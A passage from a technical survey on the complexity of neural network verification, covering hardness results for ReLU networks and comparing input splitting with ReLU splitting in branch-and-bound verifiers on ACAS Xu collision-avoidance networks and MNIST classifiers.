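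Suppose some exact verifier had polynomial expected running time on every network after this noise is added. We could then decide 3-SAT by building the network, adding the noise and running the verifier with a time limit. This would place all of NP in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most complexity theorists do not believe that NP is contained in BPP. If it is not, the theorem rules out a guarantee that noise makes every network easy to verify. The theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer and at most three incoming weights per neuron.

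The argument depends on the large gap. In a numerical check with copies of the eight-clause formula, Soltanalian measured the noise level that the sensitivity bound could tolerate in half of the trials. When every copy had a false clause, this level stayed near 0.0011 as the number of copies increased from 1 to 128. When only one copy had a false clause, it fell to 0.0000085.

### A clique problem with few inputs

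The clause network has one input per variable, so results based on it don't cover networks with few inputs. When the number of inputs and the depth are both fixed, enumerating all activation regions takes polynomial time. Froese and colleagues asked whether the number of inputs has to appear in the exponent of that polynomial.

Their construction starts from a graph whose nodes have k colours. The question is whether we can choose one node of each colour so that every two chosen nodes are joined by an edge. Such a choice is called a k-coloured clique. The network has one input per colour, and the value of that input selects a node:

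- Every node gets a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, 21 have this property.
- For each colour, a function of that input has a spike of height 1 at the number of every node of that colour and is zero elsewhere. A spike takes three ReLUs.
- For each pair of colours, a function of the sum of the two inputs has a spike of height 1 for every edge between those colours. If nodes 2 and 8 are joined, there is a spike at 10, which no other pair can reach.

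The output is the sum of all these functions. If the graph has a k-coloured clique, the maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2, because every function can be at the top of a spike. Otherwise, at every input at least one function is zero, and the maximum is at least 1 lower. With three colours, the verifier has to distinguish a maximum of 6 from one of at most 5. The network has only k inputs, but 3 ReLUs for every node and every edge.

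This construction lets known lower bounds on the time needed to find cliques apply to verification. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the assumption that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(o(n)) time, where o(n) is any function that grows more slowly than n. It implies that finding a clique of size k in a graph with n nodes takes n^(Ω(k)) time, where the exponent grows at least in proportion to k. The network has d = k inputs, so under this hypothesis no verifier can run in ρ(d) · N^(o(d)) time on all networks, where N is the length of the network's description and ρ is any function.

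Enumerating the regions of a network with one hidden layer of n neurons takes about n^d steps, so the exponent d matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. Froese and colleagues leave open whether an exponent of c·d with c below 1 is possible.

Fixed-parameter tractability would have been a more favourable result. It means a running time of ρ(d) · N^c, with the same exponent c for every d. Even with only d = 5 inputs and N = 1,000, 2^d · N is 32,000, while N^d is 10^15. Researchers measure this kind of hardness with a series of classes, W[1], W[2] and so on, defined through logical circuits of increasing complexity. A W[1]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable only if every problem in W[1] is, which would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

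Froese and colleagues prove that finding a positive output of an ℓ-layer network is W[ℓ−1]-hard with respect to the input dimension, so each extra hidden layer raises the proven hardness by one level of the W-hierarchy. In the deeper constructions, the inputs list which variables of a formula are true. The first hidden layer decodes this list, and each later layer evaluates one level of the formula's "and" or "or" operations.

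If the depth is unlimited, verification is NP-hard even with one input. A single number can encode the whole list as its digits in base n, and the first hidden layers extract one digit each. Small d therefore makes verification easy only if the network is also small or has a simple structure. Sparse connections and moderate weights are not enough, since the clique network has both.

The clique network is hard for input splitting because its spikes are narrow compared with the box. For a graph with |V| nodes, the node numbers can reach about |V|³, while each spike is at most half a unit wide. The ratio C·r₀/δ therefore grows with the graph, and the covering bound raises this ratio to the power k.

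### From running time to tree size

A lower bound on running time implies a lower bound on tree size if the verifier needs only polynomial time to choose each split and to bound each subproblem. If such a verifier always proved true properties with trees of at most T subproblems, we could stop it after T subproblems and conclude that any property still unproved is false. We would then decide the verification problem in T times a polynomial number of steps. So under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, T cannot be as small as ρ(d) · N^(o(d)) for all networks.

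This does not rule out small trees that are hard to find. In the maximum network, the tree has either d or 2^(d−1) leaves, depending on the order of the splits. A verifier that takes exponential time to choose splits could, in principle, find small trees for hard networks too.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Membership in NP requires a short certificate for each violation. An earlier proof used the violating input itself but did not show that its coordinates could be written with few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the state of each neuron, active or inactive. Once the states are fixed, a linear program finds a violating input, and standard results guarantee one with a short description.

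Proving that no violation exists is the complementary problem, so it is coNP-complete. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) show in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that it stays coNP-hard for any input set that contains an open set, so the difficulty does not come from a complicated input set.

If every true property had a polynomial-size certificate that a program could check in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP. A polynomial-size tree is such a certificate if a program can check its leaves in polynomial time. So if NP and coNP differ, some true properties have no tree of this kind, whichever splits the verifier uses and however tight its relaxations are. This argument does not yield a specific hard network or a growth rate more precise than "faster than any polynomial".

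### Lower bounds that need no assumption

For specific methods, we can prove that trees are large without assuming anything about NP. Most such results concern integer programs, whose variables must take whole-number values, a requirement that branch and bound relaxes. *Complexity of branch-and-bound and cutting planes in mixed-integer optimization - II* (Basu, Conforti and colleagues, 2020) describes Jeroslow's classic example, in which the task is to find values of 0 or 1 for x₁, …, xₙ that sum to n/2, where n is odd. This is impossible because n/2 is not a whole number, but branching on single variables takes exponentially many steps to prove it.

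We can turn this example into a ReLU network on the box [0, 1]ⁿ:

f(x) = n/2 − 2 · Σᵢ ReLU(xᵢ − ½) + 2 · ReLU(Σᵢ xᵢ − n/2).

This equals Σᵢ min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ) + |Σᵢ xᵢ − n/2|. The first part is zero only if every input is 0 or 1, and then the second part is at least ½. The true minimum is ½, but the triangle relaxation drops min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ) for every neuron that is not yet split, so the root bound is 0.

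A subproblem stays open as long as its inputs can still add up to n/2. It closes only when (n + 1)/2 of the inputs are on the same side of ½. Counting the paths that end this way gives

C(n + 1, (n + 1)/2)

leaves. With 21 inputs, this is 705,432. The order of the splits makes no difference, and neither does refreshing the bounds. Input splitting needs at least as many leaves, and cutting each input at ½ achieves this number.

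This network has u = n + 1 unstable neurons, so the tree has C(u, u/2) leaves, or about 2^u · √(2/(πu)). For u = 22, this is about a sixth of the upper limit 2^u. The independent pairs gave only about 2^(u/2) leaves, and the maximum network came close to 2^u only when the verifier split it in a bad order. The Ω(2^U) worst-case growth stated by Zhou and colleagues is therefore correct for this relaxation up to a factor of about √U, although their counting argument does not prove it.

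Some results about integer programs do not carry over to networks. Jeroslow's problem has a tree with 3 nodes if the solver may split on the sum, with Σxᵢ ≤ (n − 1)/2 in one part and Σxᵢ ≥ (n + 1)/2 in the other. The problem requires the sum to be n/2, so both parts are empty. The solver can skip the values in between because the variables are whole numbers. A network's inputs are continuous, so a split on the last ReLU gives Σxᵢ ≤ n/2 and Σxᵢ ≥ n/2. Neither part closes, because both contain points whose sum is n/2.

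Dey, Dubey and Molinaro (2021), in *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees*, study a problem that remains hard even with splits on sums. Its 2ⁿ constraints each exclude one corner of the box [0, 1]ⁿ. If a leaf's split constraints allow two corners, they also allow their midpoint. That midpoint has a coordinate of ½, so it satisfies all the original constraints and the leaf is not empty. Each leaf therefore allows at most one corner, and the tree has at least 2ⁿ leaves. An exponential lower bound still holds when Gaussian noise is added to the coefficients.

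ReLUs can express all 2ⁿ constraints at once as Σᵢ min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ) ≥ ½, with only one neuron per input. A tree with 2ⁿ leaves is therefore large compared with the network, which would not be true if each constraint needed its own neuron. Subtracting the sum from itself gives cancelling pairs with separate inputs, as in network C.

For logical formulas, the relevant proof system is tree-like resolution, whose proofs correspond to trees that split on variables until every leaf makes some clause false. On the clause network, the verifier can close a subproblem slightly earlier, because its linear program also detects contradictions that follow from repeatedly setting the last undecided literal of a clause to true. If these steps end without a contradiction, setting the remaining variables to ½ satisfies the linear program, so the subproblem stays open. Writing the forced steps as splits replaces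 each leaf of the verifier's tree with at most n + 1 leaves of a resolution tree. So if resolution needs at least L leaves, a verifier that only cuts inputs and splits literal neurons needs at least L/(n + 1).

Gläser and Pfetsch (2023), in *Sub-Exponential Lower Bounds for Branch-and-Bound with General Disjunctions via Interpolation*, prove a lower bound for a stronger system, in which the solver may split on any integer linear combination of variables. Earlier bounds were exponential in the number of variables, but only for problems with very many constraints or with some other caveat. Gläser and Pfetsch show that for random formulas with n variables, a polynomial number of clauses and clause lengths proportional to log n, with high probability every tree that proves the formula unsatisfiable has size at least 2^(n^c) for some fixed c > 0.

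The clause network also works for these longer clauses if we multiply its output by 3. Each clause then contributes 2 · Σⱼ ReLU(ℓⱼ − ½) − ReLU(Σⱼ ℓⱼ − 1), which is 1 for a true clause of any length. The bound of Gläser and Pfetsch therefore applies to both input cuts and splits on literal neurons. It gives polynomial-size networks for which every such tree has superpolynomial size. This result does not assume that NP differs from coNP.

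These bounds assume the triangle relaxation or a weaker one. For a network with one hidden layer, a joint relaxation of all the neurons gives the exact minimum without any split, but computing the relaxation becomes the hard part. Verifiers can also add cutting planes, which are linear constraints that hold for the real network but not for its relaxation. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) takes them from an integer-programming solver, and *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) derives them from subproblems that the search has already closed. A lower bound for plain splitting does not automatically apply to such verifiers. For example, in Jeroslow's integer program, rounding the constraint Σxᵢ ≤ n/2 down to Σxᵢ ≤ (n − 1)/2 proves infeasibility at once.

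### Do trained networks resemble these constructions?

Practical networks are not trained to encode clique problems, and the worst-case theorems do not rule out that a trained network has a structure that keeps its trees small. Froese and colleagues write that a verifier could avoid the hardness if the network had few regions and they were easy to list. They consider it unclear which natural assumptions would ensure this and whether trained networks satisfy them. They suggest training methods that make verification easier, or special architectures.

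Soltanalian's theorem answers only one version of this objection, that hard networks need exactly tuned weights. It does not predict how long a verifier takes on a trained network, because noise of size 2^−11 barely changes the worst-case network, whereas training moves the weights a long way and in a direction that depends on the data. Soltanalian also notes that the theorem does not rule out fast algorithms when the input dimension is fixed, few neurons are unstable, or training produces large margins.

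## Aircraft collision avoidance: five inputs and 300 neurons

The worst-case networks show how large a tree can get, but nobody trained them for a practical task. Researchers have tested both kinds of split most thoroughly on 45 networks trained for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has only 5 inputs but 300 ReLUs, which seems ideal for input splitting. Experiments partly confirm this, but tree size depends more on the quality of the bounds than on the kind of split.

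### The networks and their properties

The designers of ACAS Xu first computed a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the 45 networks that could replace the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each turn these inputs into five scores, one for each possible advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

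Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks, φ₁ to φ₁₀. The first four apply to most or all of the networks, and the other six apply to one network each. For example, φ₉ requires the network to advise a strong left turn if the intruder is nearby in a certain position, even though the previous advisory was weak right. Some of its input intervals are narrow, such as the one for the intruder's heading, which can vary by only 0.01 radians. The function f is the lowest score among the other four advisories minus the score for strong left.

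The general limits on the size of ReLU-splitting trees are too large to be useful here. There are 2^300 combinations of neuron states, or about 10^90. With five inputs, the layer-by-layer limit on the number of activation regions is still about 10^38. The formula N^d/d!, which gave the right order of magnitude for small trained networks, gives 20 billion. Even 20 billion subproblems are too many for a verifier to visit at a fraction of a second each, so a practical proof needs a tree that does not separate most of the regions from each other.

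### Reluplex: splitting as a last resort

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. It treats every neuron's input and output as separate variables and adjusts their values until all the linear constraints hold. It then finds a ReLU whose output does not match its input and repairs it by changing one of the two. If the repair breaks a linear constraint, Reluplex fixes that constraint before repairing another ReLU. It splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times.

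Reluplex also narrows the neurons' ranges during the search. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, or about 30 of the 300, all the others were stable. The same effect made network B easy when its bounds were refreshed, because one split stabilised about half of the other neurons.

The trees were still large. Property φ₁ limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in a total of 394,517 seconds, or about four and a half days, and timed out on the other four. The 41 proofs took 1,522,384 splits, about 37,000 per network. The deepest path in each tree had 47 splits on average.

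The size of the input box also affects ReLU splitting. In a separate test, Katz and colleagues checked whether the advisory could change near a given input point. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds when each input could move by 0.01, but 14,560 seconds when each could move by 0.1. A wider box leaves more neurons unstable and makes their triangles larger.

### ReluVal: cutting the box

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced ReluVal, a verifier that splits only the input box and uses no linear programs. It bounds each neuron with a symbolic interval, which stores the lower and upper bounds as linear functions of the inputs so that terms can cancel.

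In one example, x is in [4, 6] and y is in [1, 5]. Two active neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is their difference. Interval arithmetic gives the neurons the ranges [11, 27] and [5, 11], which puts the difference in [0, 22]. Symbolic intervals simplify the difference to x + 2y, which lies in [6, 16]. This proves, without any splits, that the output stays below 20.

Cancellation is less complete when a neuron is unstable. ReluVal then replaces the lower function with 0, and it replaces the upper function with a constant unless that function is positive on the whole box. These bounds are looser than the triangle relaxation, so ReluVal relies on cutting the box to make neurons stable.

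To choose a cut, ReluVal bounds the gradient of the output with respect to each input, multiplies that bound by the width of the input's interval, and halves the interval with the largest product. If the output only rises or only falls as an input increases, ReluVal checks just the two ends of that input's interval instead of cutting it.

ReluVal finished φ₁ on all 45 networks in about 4 hours, while Reluplex had not finished after five days. The average speedup over all properties was 200-fold, but it varied widely by property. On φ₂ the two verifiers took about the same time, on φ₃ ReluVal was twice as fast, and on φ₆ it was 4,729 times as fast. ReluVal also ran in parallel, so these ratios are weak evidence about tree size.

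Wang and colleagues also found that symbolic intervals reduced the average depth of ReluVal's trees by up to 49% compared with plain interval arithmetic. Choosing which input to split by gradient, instead of in a fixed sequence, reduced the average depth by about 11% and the running time by up to 96%. A small reduction in depth can save so much time because removing four levels from a full binary tree of 40 eliminates 94% of its leaves.

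### Different splits with the same bounds

Reluplex and ReluVal differ in both their splits and their bounds, so comparing their speeds can't show which difference matters more. Bunel and colleagues built verifiers that use the same bounds and ran them on 188 ACAS Xu properties, with one processor core and a limit of two hours per property.

| Method | Kind of split | How it chooses the split | Ranges of hidden neurons | Average time per subproblem |
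|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | Input | Best estimated bound | Refreshed by linear programs | 1.81 s |
| BaB | Input | Longest edge | Refreshed by linear programs | 2.11 s |
| reluBaB | ReLU | First unstable neuron in the earliest possible layer | Refreshed by linear programs | 1.69 s |
| Reluplex | ReLU | Neuron that needed the most repairs | Narrowed during the search | 0.30 s |
| Planet | ReLU | No priority | One relaxation for the whole search | 0.0015 s |

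Reluplex solved 79.26% of the properties in two hours, and BaBSB solved 98.40% in one hour. BaBSB matched Reluplex's success rate in about a hundredth of the time. Part of this difference comes from software, since Reluplex and Planet used a free linear programming solver and the three new methods used a commercial one that may be faster. The percentages also include false properties, for which tree size is not the main issue. Planet solved none of the false properties, while the new methods were very fast on them.

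BaB and reluBaB allow a more controlled comparison because they use the same relaxation, solver and rule for refreshing bounds, and differ only in what they split. Their results on ACAS Xu were close, and Bunel and colleagues conclude that the kind of split contributed little.

This is less surprising given that reluBaB starts by splitting neurons in the first layer, because those splits also cut the input box in two, though at an angle. No method in the test combined fully refreshed bounds with a good rule for choosing neurons, so we do not know how the best ReLU-splitting tree would compare with BaBSB's.

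The choice of which input to split made a much larger difference. For each of the five inputs, BaBSB computes a fast lower bound on both halves of the box and keeps the lower of the two, then splits the input for which this value is highest. On a subset of 20 properties, this produced about a tenth as many subproblems as cutting the longest edge. The extra bounds take little time to compute when there are only five inputs.

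Recomputing the bounds had an even larger effect. Planet and reluBaB both split ReLUs and use the triangle relaxation, but reluBaB recomputes the relaxation for every subproblem. Each subproblem therefore takes over 1,000 times as long on average, yet reluBaB clearly outperformed Planet. By these averages, reluBaB can finish a proof sooner than Planet only if its tree is more than 1,000 times smaller.

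### Choosing the input to cut

ReluVal's gradient rule favours splitting inputs that strongly affect the output. But these inputs don't necessarily make the bounds loose, because the relaxation gap comes only from unstable neurons. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues, 2019) developed a rule that estimates how each split would change the neurons' ranges.

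Their verifier finds these ranges by linear programming. Along with each minimum or maximum, the solver returns multipliers called shadow prices, which give the rate at which that result would change if one side of the box moved. The verifier carries these rates forward through the layers to estimate every neuron's range [lⱼ, uⱼ] after each possible cut. For each neuron that would still be unstable, it computes −uⱼlⱼ, the numerator of the triangle's gap, and it chooses the cut with the smallest sum.

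The table compares shadow prices with the gradient rule, using the same bounds for both. It also gives the number of splits Reluplex needed. A binary tree has about two subproblems per split. For properties that cover several networks, the numbers are totals.

| Property | Networks | Reluplex: ReLU splits | Input cuts by gradient: subproblems | Input cuts by shadow prices: subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
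| φ₁ | 45 (Reluplex: 41) | 1,522,384 | 5,241 | 4,541 |
| φ₃ | 42 | 52,080 | 464 | 164 |
| φ₄ | 42 | 23,940 | 84 | 82 |
| φ₅ | 1 | 58,914 | 491 | 369 |
| φ₆ | 1 | 548,496 | over 1,808 (unfinished) | 1,210 |
| φ₉ | 1 | 227,002 | 947 | 737 |
| φ₁₀ | 1 | 88,520 | 105 | 63 |

Shadow prices made the tree smaller for every property in the table, by 2% on φ₄ and by 65% on φ₃. On φ₈, they increased the number of subproblems from 95 to 245. But φ₈ is false, so this count depends on how soon the search found a violation. Neither rule finished φ₇ within three hours.

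The difference between Reluplex and the two input-splitting columns is far larger, but the bounds also differ. Reluplex only requires an unstable neuron's output to lie between the triangle's two lower edges and the constant uⱼ, and does not use the slanted top edge. Rubies-Royo and colleagues solve two linear programs for every neuron on every box.

ReluVal's trees help separate the two effects, because ReluVal also cuts inputs by gradient but has looser bounds. In *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, Hjort and Rezine (2026) ran ReluVal on φ₁ and counted 621,592 leaves for a single network. With bounds from linear programs, the gradient rule needed only 5,241 subproblems for all 45 networks together. Since both verifiers chose which inputs to cut in much the same way, the better bounds made the tree at least a hundred times smaller.

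Verifiers can also get tight bounds without linear programs. Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022), in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, improved symbolic intervals by treating the outputs of up to 20 unstable neurons as additional variables. If such a neuron feeds two later neurons and the network subtracts one of these from the other, the new variable can cancel. This would not happen if the verifier had already replaced it with separate lower and upper bounds. Too many new variables make the bounds worse, however, because they hide the original inputs, which then cannot cancel.

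Their verifier, DPNeurifyFV, also has its own rule for choosing inputs. The score of input k is

½ · (width of its interval) · Σⱼ (|lⱼₖ| + |uⱼₖ|),

where the sum covers the unstable neurons, and lⱼₖ and uⱼₖ are the coefficients of input k in neuron j's lower and upper bounds. For one hidden layer, this is similar to the term cₖ·rₖ in the previous estimate of effective dimension, but it ignores the output weights.

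On φ₁ to φ₄ for all 45 networks, DPNeurifyFV solved 178 of 180 instances in a total of 52.73 seconds, using one processor thread and a limit of 60 seconds each. Under the same conditions, nnenum, the best verifier on ACAS Xu in the 2021 verification competition, solved 175 in 1,048 seconds. Kern and colleagues also switched off parts of their method. The results for true properties were:

| Version of DPNeurifyFV | Properties proved | Total time |
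|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 133 | 39.91 s |
| Without the new rule for choosing inputs | 132 | 245.58 s |
| Without additional variables | 124 | 1,253.53 s |

Removing the rule made the verifier 6 times slower, while removing the additional variables made it 31 times slower and left nine more properties unproved. Better bounds again helped more than better cuts. Kern and colleagues report running times but not how many subproblems each version needed.

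### Cutting along a neuron's kink

All these input-splitting methods cut parallel to the coordinate axes, so they cannot follow a diagonal kink. Hjort and Rezine's verifier, DCut, can cut the input box at any angle. It selects an unstable neuron and takes the linear lower bound L(x) and upper bound U(x) that symbolic intervals provide for the neuron's input. It then creates up to three subproblems:

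- L(x) ≥ 0, where the neuron must be active.
- U(x) ≤ 0, where the neuron must be inactive.
- L(x) ≤ 0 ≤ U(x), where the neuron may still be unstable.

For a neuron in the first layer, L and U are equal, so the third part is only the kink. In deeper layers, where kinks can bend, the third part is a strip that contains the kink. Looser symbolic bounds make the strip wider.

Symbolic intervals need a box as input, and a slanted cut leaves parts that are not boxes. DCut therefore rotates the coordinate system so that one axis is perpendicular to the cut, finds the smallest box around the part in these coordinates, and propagates bounds through the network from that box. Finding the box requires linear programs, but they contain only the five inputs and the cuts made so far, not the neurons. DCut also stores the tightest range it has found for each neuron and uses it in later subproblems.

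In their small example, the task is to prove that the maximum of x and y on the square [0, 1]² is at most 1. Bisection never finishes, as in network A with zero margin, but DCut needs only one cut along the diagonal.

On ACAS Xu, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.53% of instances. On the φ₁ network where ReluVal needed 621,592 leaves, DCut needed 17,532, about 35 times fewer. On one φ₃ network, the number fell from 33,000 to 64. But DCut was faster in only 11.59% of instances, because solving its linear programs takes longer than computing ReluVal's simple bounds.

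Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal to isolate the effect of slanted cuts, but the two tools also compute bounds differently. DCut uses a tighter relaxation from ReluVal's successor, Neurify, and reuses old ranges, so better bounds may explain part of the improvement. The shadow-price experiments also show that slanted cuts are not necessary for small trees on these networks. With ranges from linear programs, axis-parallel cuts needed fewer than 5,300 subproblems for φ₁ on all 45 networks, while DCut needed 17,532 leaves on one of them. Testing DCut with the same linear-programming bounds would show how much slanting the cuts helps.

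### Checking every point of a grid

With only five inputs, a verifier can also avoid the search tree altogether. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, round the inputs to a fixed grid before they enter the network. This leaves finitely many combinations of input values, and the verifier runs the network on each one.

Their grid follows the lookup table, with 32 distances, 41 values for each of the two angles, and 4 values for each of the two speeds. This gives 32 · 41 · 41 · 4 · 4 = 860,672 points. They could not obtain the original training data, so they trained two networks, one with five hidden layers of 50 neurons and one with seven hidden layers of 100. Running every grid point took 0.384 seconds on the small network and 0.866 seconds on the large one. Running the 60 grid points in the box for φ₉ took 0.002 seconds on either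 network.

ReluVal, which has to cover the continuous box, proved φ₉ in 0.622 seconds on the small network and 171 seconds on the large one. With the same inputs and property, the large network has 2.8 times as many neurons but took 275 times as long to verify. Wang and colleagues had reported 15,640 seconds on the original ACAS Xu network for φ₉, which has six layers of 50 neurons. The machines differed, but a difference this large suggests that the trained weights matter a great deal. The numbers of inputs and neurons are not enough to predict how hard a network is to verify.

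Enumeration proves the property only for the network with rounded inputs. The original network may still violate it between grid points. If the aircraft runs the rounded version, this doesn't matter, and the check also avoids rounding errors in the verifier's arithmetic. Jia and Rinard argue that rounding inputs is acceptable for this system because earlier simulations that used the nearest table entry gave effective advisories.

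The number of grid points is the product of the number of values per input, so it grows exponentially with the number of inputs d, like the covering bound for input splitting. A sixth input with 41 values would raise it to 35 million. But the application sets the grid's spacing, so a small margin or a large relaxation gap does not add points.

### What current verifiers do on small problems

Several general verifiers now use input splitting for problems of this size, even if they otherwise split ReLUs. NeuralSAT, the verifier in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), normally searches over neuron states but has an input-splitting mode for small problems such as ACAS Xu. The paper describes the same technique in earlier tools, including Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 verification competition, also supports both kinds of split.

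Neurify, from the same group as ReluVal, splits ReLUs instead of the input domain and calls a linear programming solver. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced Neurify, explains that input bisection becomes drastically less efficient as the number of inputs grows.

On most ACAS Xu properties, good verifiers now differ by only seconds. Larger differences persisted for longer on property φ₇, which has a large input box and states that the network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. According to Jia and Rinard, the first verifier to handle each instance of φ₁ to φ₄ within ten minutes still needed 1.7 hours for φ₇.

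### Few inputs, but opposite results

Bunel and colleagues also ran BaB and reluBaB on two other sets of networks with few inputs. Input splitting did better on one set and ReLU splitting did better on the other, whereas the two methods were about equal on ACAS Xu.

The first set, CollisionDetection, has 500 properties of a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The network has 6 inputs and two hidden layers, with 40 and 19 neurons. Most methods, including BaB, solved nearly all the properties within about 10 seconds, but reluBaB was much slower. BaB and reluBaB both refresh all their bounds, so input splitting has a clear advantage here, at least over ReLU splitting with a simple rule that always picks the first unstable neuron.

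The second set is TwinStream, the random networks on which both input-splitting methods did worst, even though BaBSB chooses carefully which coordinate to split. The set covers every combination of three input sizes (5, 10 and 25), three depths, three layer widths and three margins (1, 10 and 100). All the properties are true, so no method could finish early by happening to find a violation.

Bunel and colleagues attribute this result to the strong correlation between neurons in the same layer, which lets one ReLU split affect many neurons. Another reason is probably that an ACAS Xu network's scores vary over the input box, so the search can close large parts of the box early, where f is far above zero. This can't happen with a TwinStream network, because its output is constant.

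The number of neurons also matters. Suppose a twin network has 25 inputs and one hidden layer with 5 neurons in each stream. Only the 5 neurons with negative output weights contribute to the gap, so ReLU splitting needs at most 2^5 = 32 leaves. Halving each input's range once would produce more than 33 million boxes. An ACAS Xu network instead has 60 times as many neurons as inputs.

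## Image classifiers: hundreds or thousands of inputs

ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, but an image classifier has at least one for every pixel. MNIST and CIFAR-10 are standard benchmarks. MNIST contains greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, with 28 × 28 = 784 inputs each. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs with three values for each of 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 inputs. Verifiers usually check local robustness, which means that the predicted class stays the same when every input changes by at most ε. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, common values of ε are 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255, or about 0.008, for CIFAR-10. The input box is narrow, but a verifier can split it along any of hundreds or thousands of inputs.

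### One pixel against one neuron

Suppose a first-layer neuron sums all 784 pixels with weights of ±0.05, and its input z is 0 for the original image. With ε = 0.1, each pixel can move z by at most 0.005 in either direction, so z ranges over [−3.92, 3.92] and the gap of the neuron's triangle relaxation is 1.96. If the verifier halves one pixel's interval, the range shrinks to [−3.92, 3.915] or [−3.915, 3.92], and the gap falls only to about 1.959. Fixing the neuron as active or inactive removes the gap entirely.

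Suppose this neuron and a copy of it form a cancelling pair, as in network A, with a margin of 1. ReLU splitting then needs 2 leaves. Input splitting reduces the gap fastest when every cut shortens the same end of the range, and even then it takes 516 cuts to bring the gap below 1. Every path therefore has at least 516 cuts, so the tree has at least 2^516 leaves, about 10^155.

Halving one pixel's interval narrows the range of every neuron that depends on it. For one hidden layer with d inputs and u unstable neurons whose ranges are all centred on zero, we estimate that halving one input interval removes on average about 1/(2d) of the total gap, while splitting one ReLU removes on average 1/u. With 784 pixels and 100 unstable neurons, halving an interval removes 0.06% of the gap and splitting a ReLU removes 1%. With the five inputs of ACAS Xu and up to 300 unstable neurons, the figures are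 10% and as little as 0.3%. By this estimate, splitting a ReLU removes more of the gap when u is below 2d. The estimate covers only the first split and ignores any effect on later layers.

Convolutional layers, which most image classifiers use, do not change the average. A neuron in such a layer depends on only a small patch of the image. If the patch has 4 × 4 pixels, halving one pixel's range removes about 1/32 of the neuron's gap instead of 1/1,568, but most neurons do not depend on that pixel.

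### ReLU splitting alone was not enough

Bunel and colleagues compared the two kinds of split on two convolutional MNIST networks trained for robustness. The larger network has 4,804 ReLUs, and the smaller one has the same structure but 1,226 ReLUs. They used random test images and several values of ε to create 1,000 properties for the larger network (ε from 0.14 to 0.175) and 1,200 for the smaller (ε from 0.11 to 0.14). They added the smaller network because each linear program took more than 2 seconds on the larger one, which allowed fewer than 1,800 within the one-hour limit. Each took 0.17 seconds on the smaller network, which allowed about 21,000.

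They first gave each method 100 seconds on easy properties, which a commercial mixed-integer solver could settle in that time.

| Method | Kind of split | Easy properties solved in 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Planet, Reluplex, Neurify | ReLU | None |
| reluBaB (all ranges refreshed by linear programs) | ReLU | None |
| BaBSB | Input | Some, but far fewer than the mixed-integer solver |
| ERAN (relaxations combined with a mixed-integer solver) | ReLU states, inside the solver | About as many as the mixed-integer solver |
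| BaBSR (cheap ranges and a scoring rule) | ReLU | More than the mixed-integer solver |

BaBSB, the input-splitting method that did best on ACAS Xu, must compute two fast bounds for each of 784 inputs before every split. Still, it solved more of these properties than four methods that split ReLUs. ReLU splitting was therefore useful on these networks only when the method chose neurons well and used bounds that were quick enough to compute. Some of the properties are false, and Bunel and colleagues attribute part of BaBSR's success to finding violations early, so the results do not measure tree size alone.

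BaBSR's scoring rule estimates how much the lower bound on f would rise if the verifier split neuron j. It uses the slope of the triangle's top edge, tⱼ = uⱼ/(uⱼ − lⱼ), the triangle's gap, gⱼ = −uⱼlⱼ/(uⱼ − lⱼ), and the constant bⱼ that the neuron adds to its weighted sum. A backward pass through the relaxed network also gives the coefficient with which the neuron's output enters the bound. If νⱼ is minus that coefficient, the score is

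| min(tⱼνⱼbⱼ, (tⱼ − 1)νⱼbⱼ) + gⱼ · max(νⱼ, 0) |.

The last term is the neuron's gap multiplied by its influence on the output. It is zero for neurons with a positive coefficient, because their top edge does not enter the bound. The first term estimates how the contribution of the constant bⱼ changes, using the less favourable of the inactive and active cases. For example, a neuron with range [−1, 3], bⱼ = 0.2 and νⱼ = 2 has a slope of 0.75 and a gap of 0.75. The two cases give 0.3 and −0.1, so the score is −0.1 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.4.

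One backward pass scores all unstable neurons. Bunel and colleagues found that splitting neurons in very sparse convolutional layers rarely helped, so BaBSR considers those neurons only when all the other scores are small. After a split, BaBSR updates the ranges with interval arithmetic and a fast formula, then solves one linear program for the final bound.

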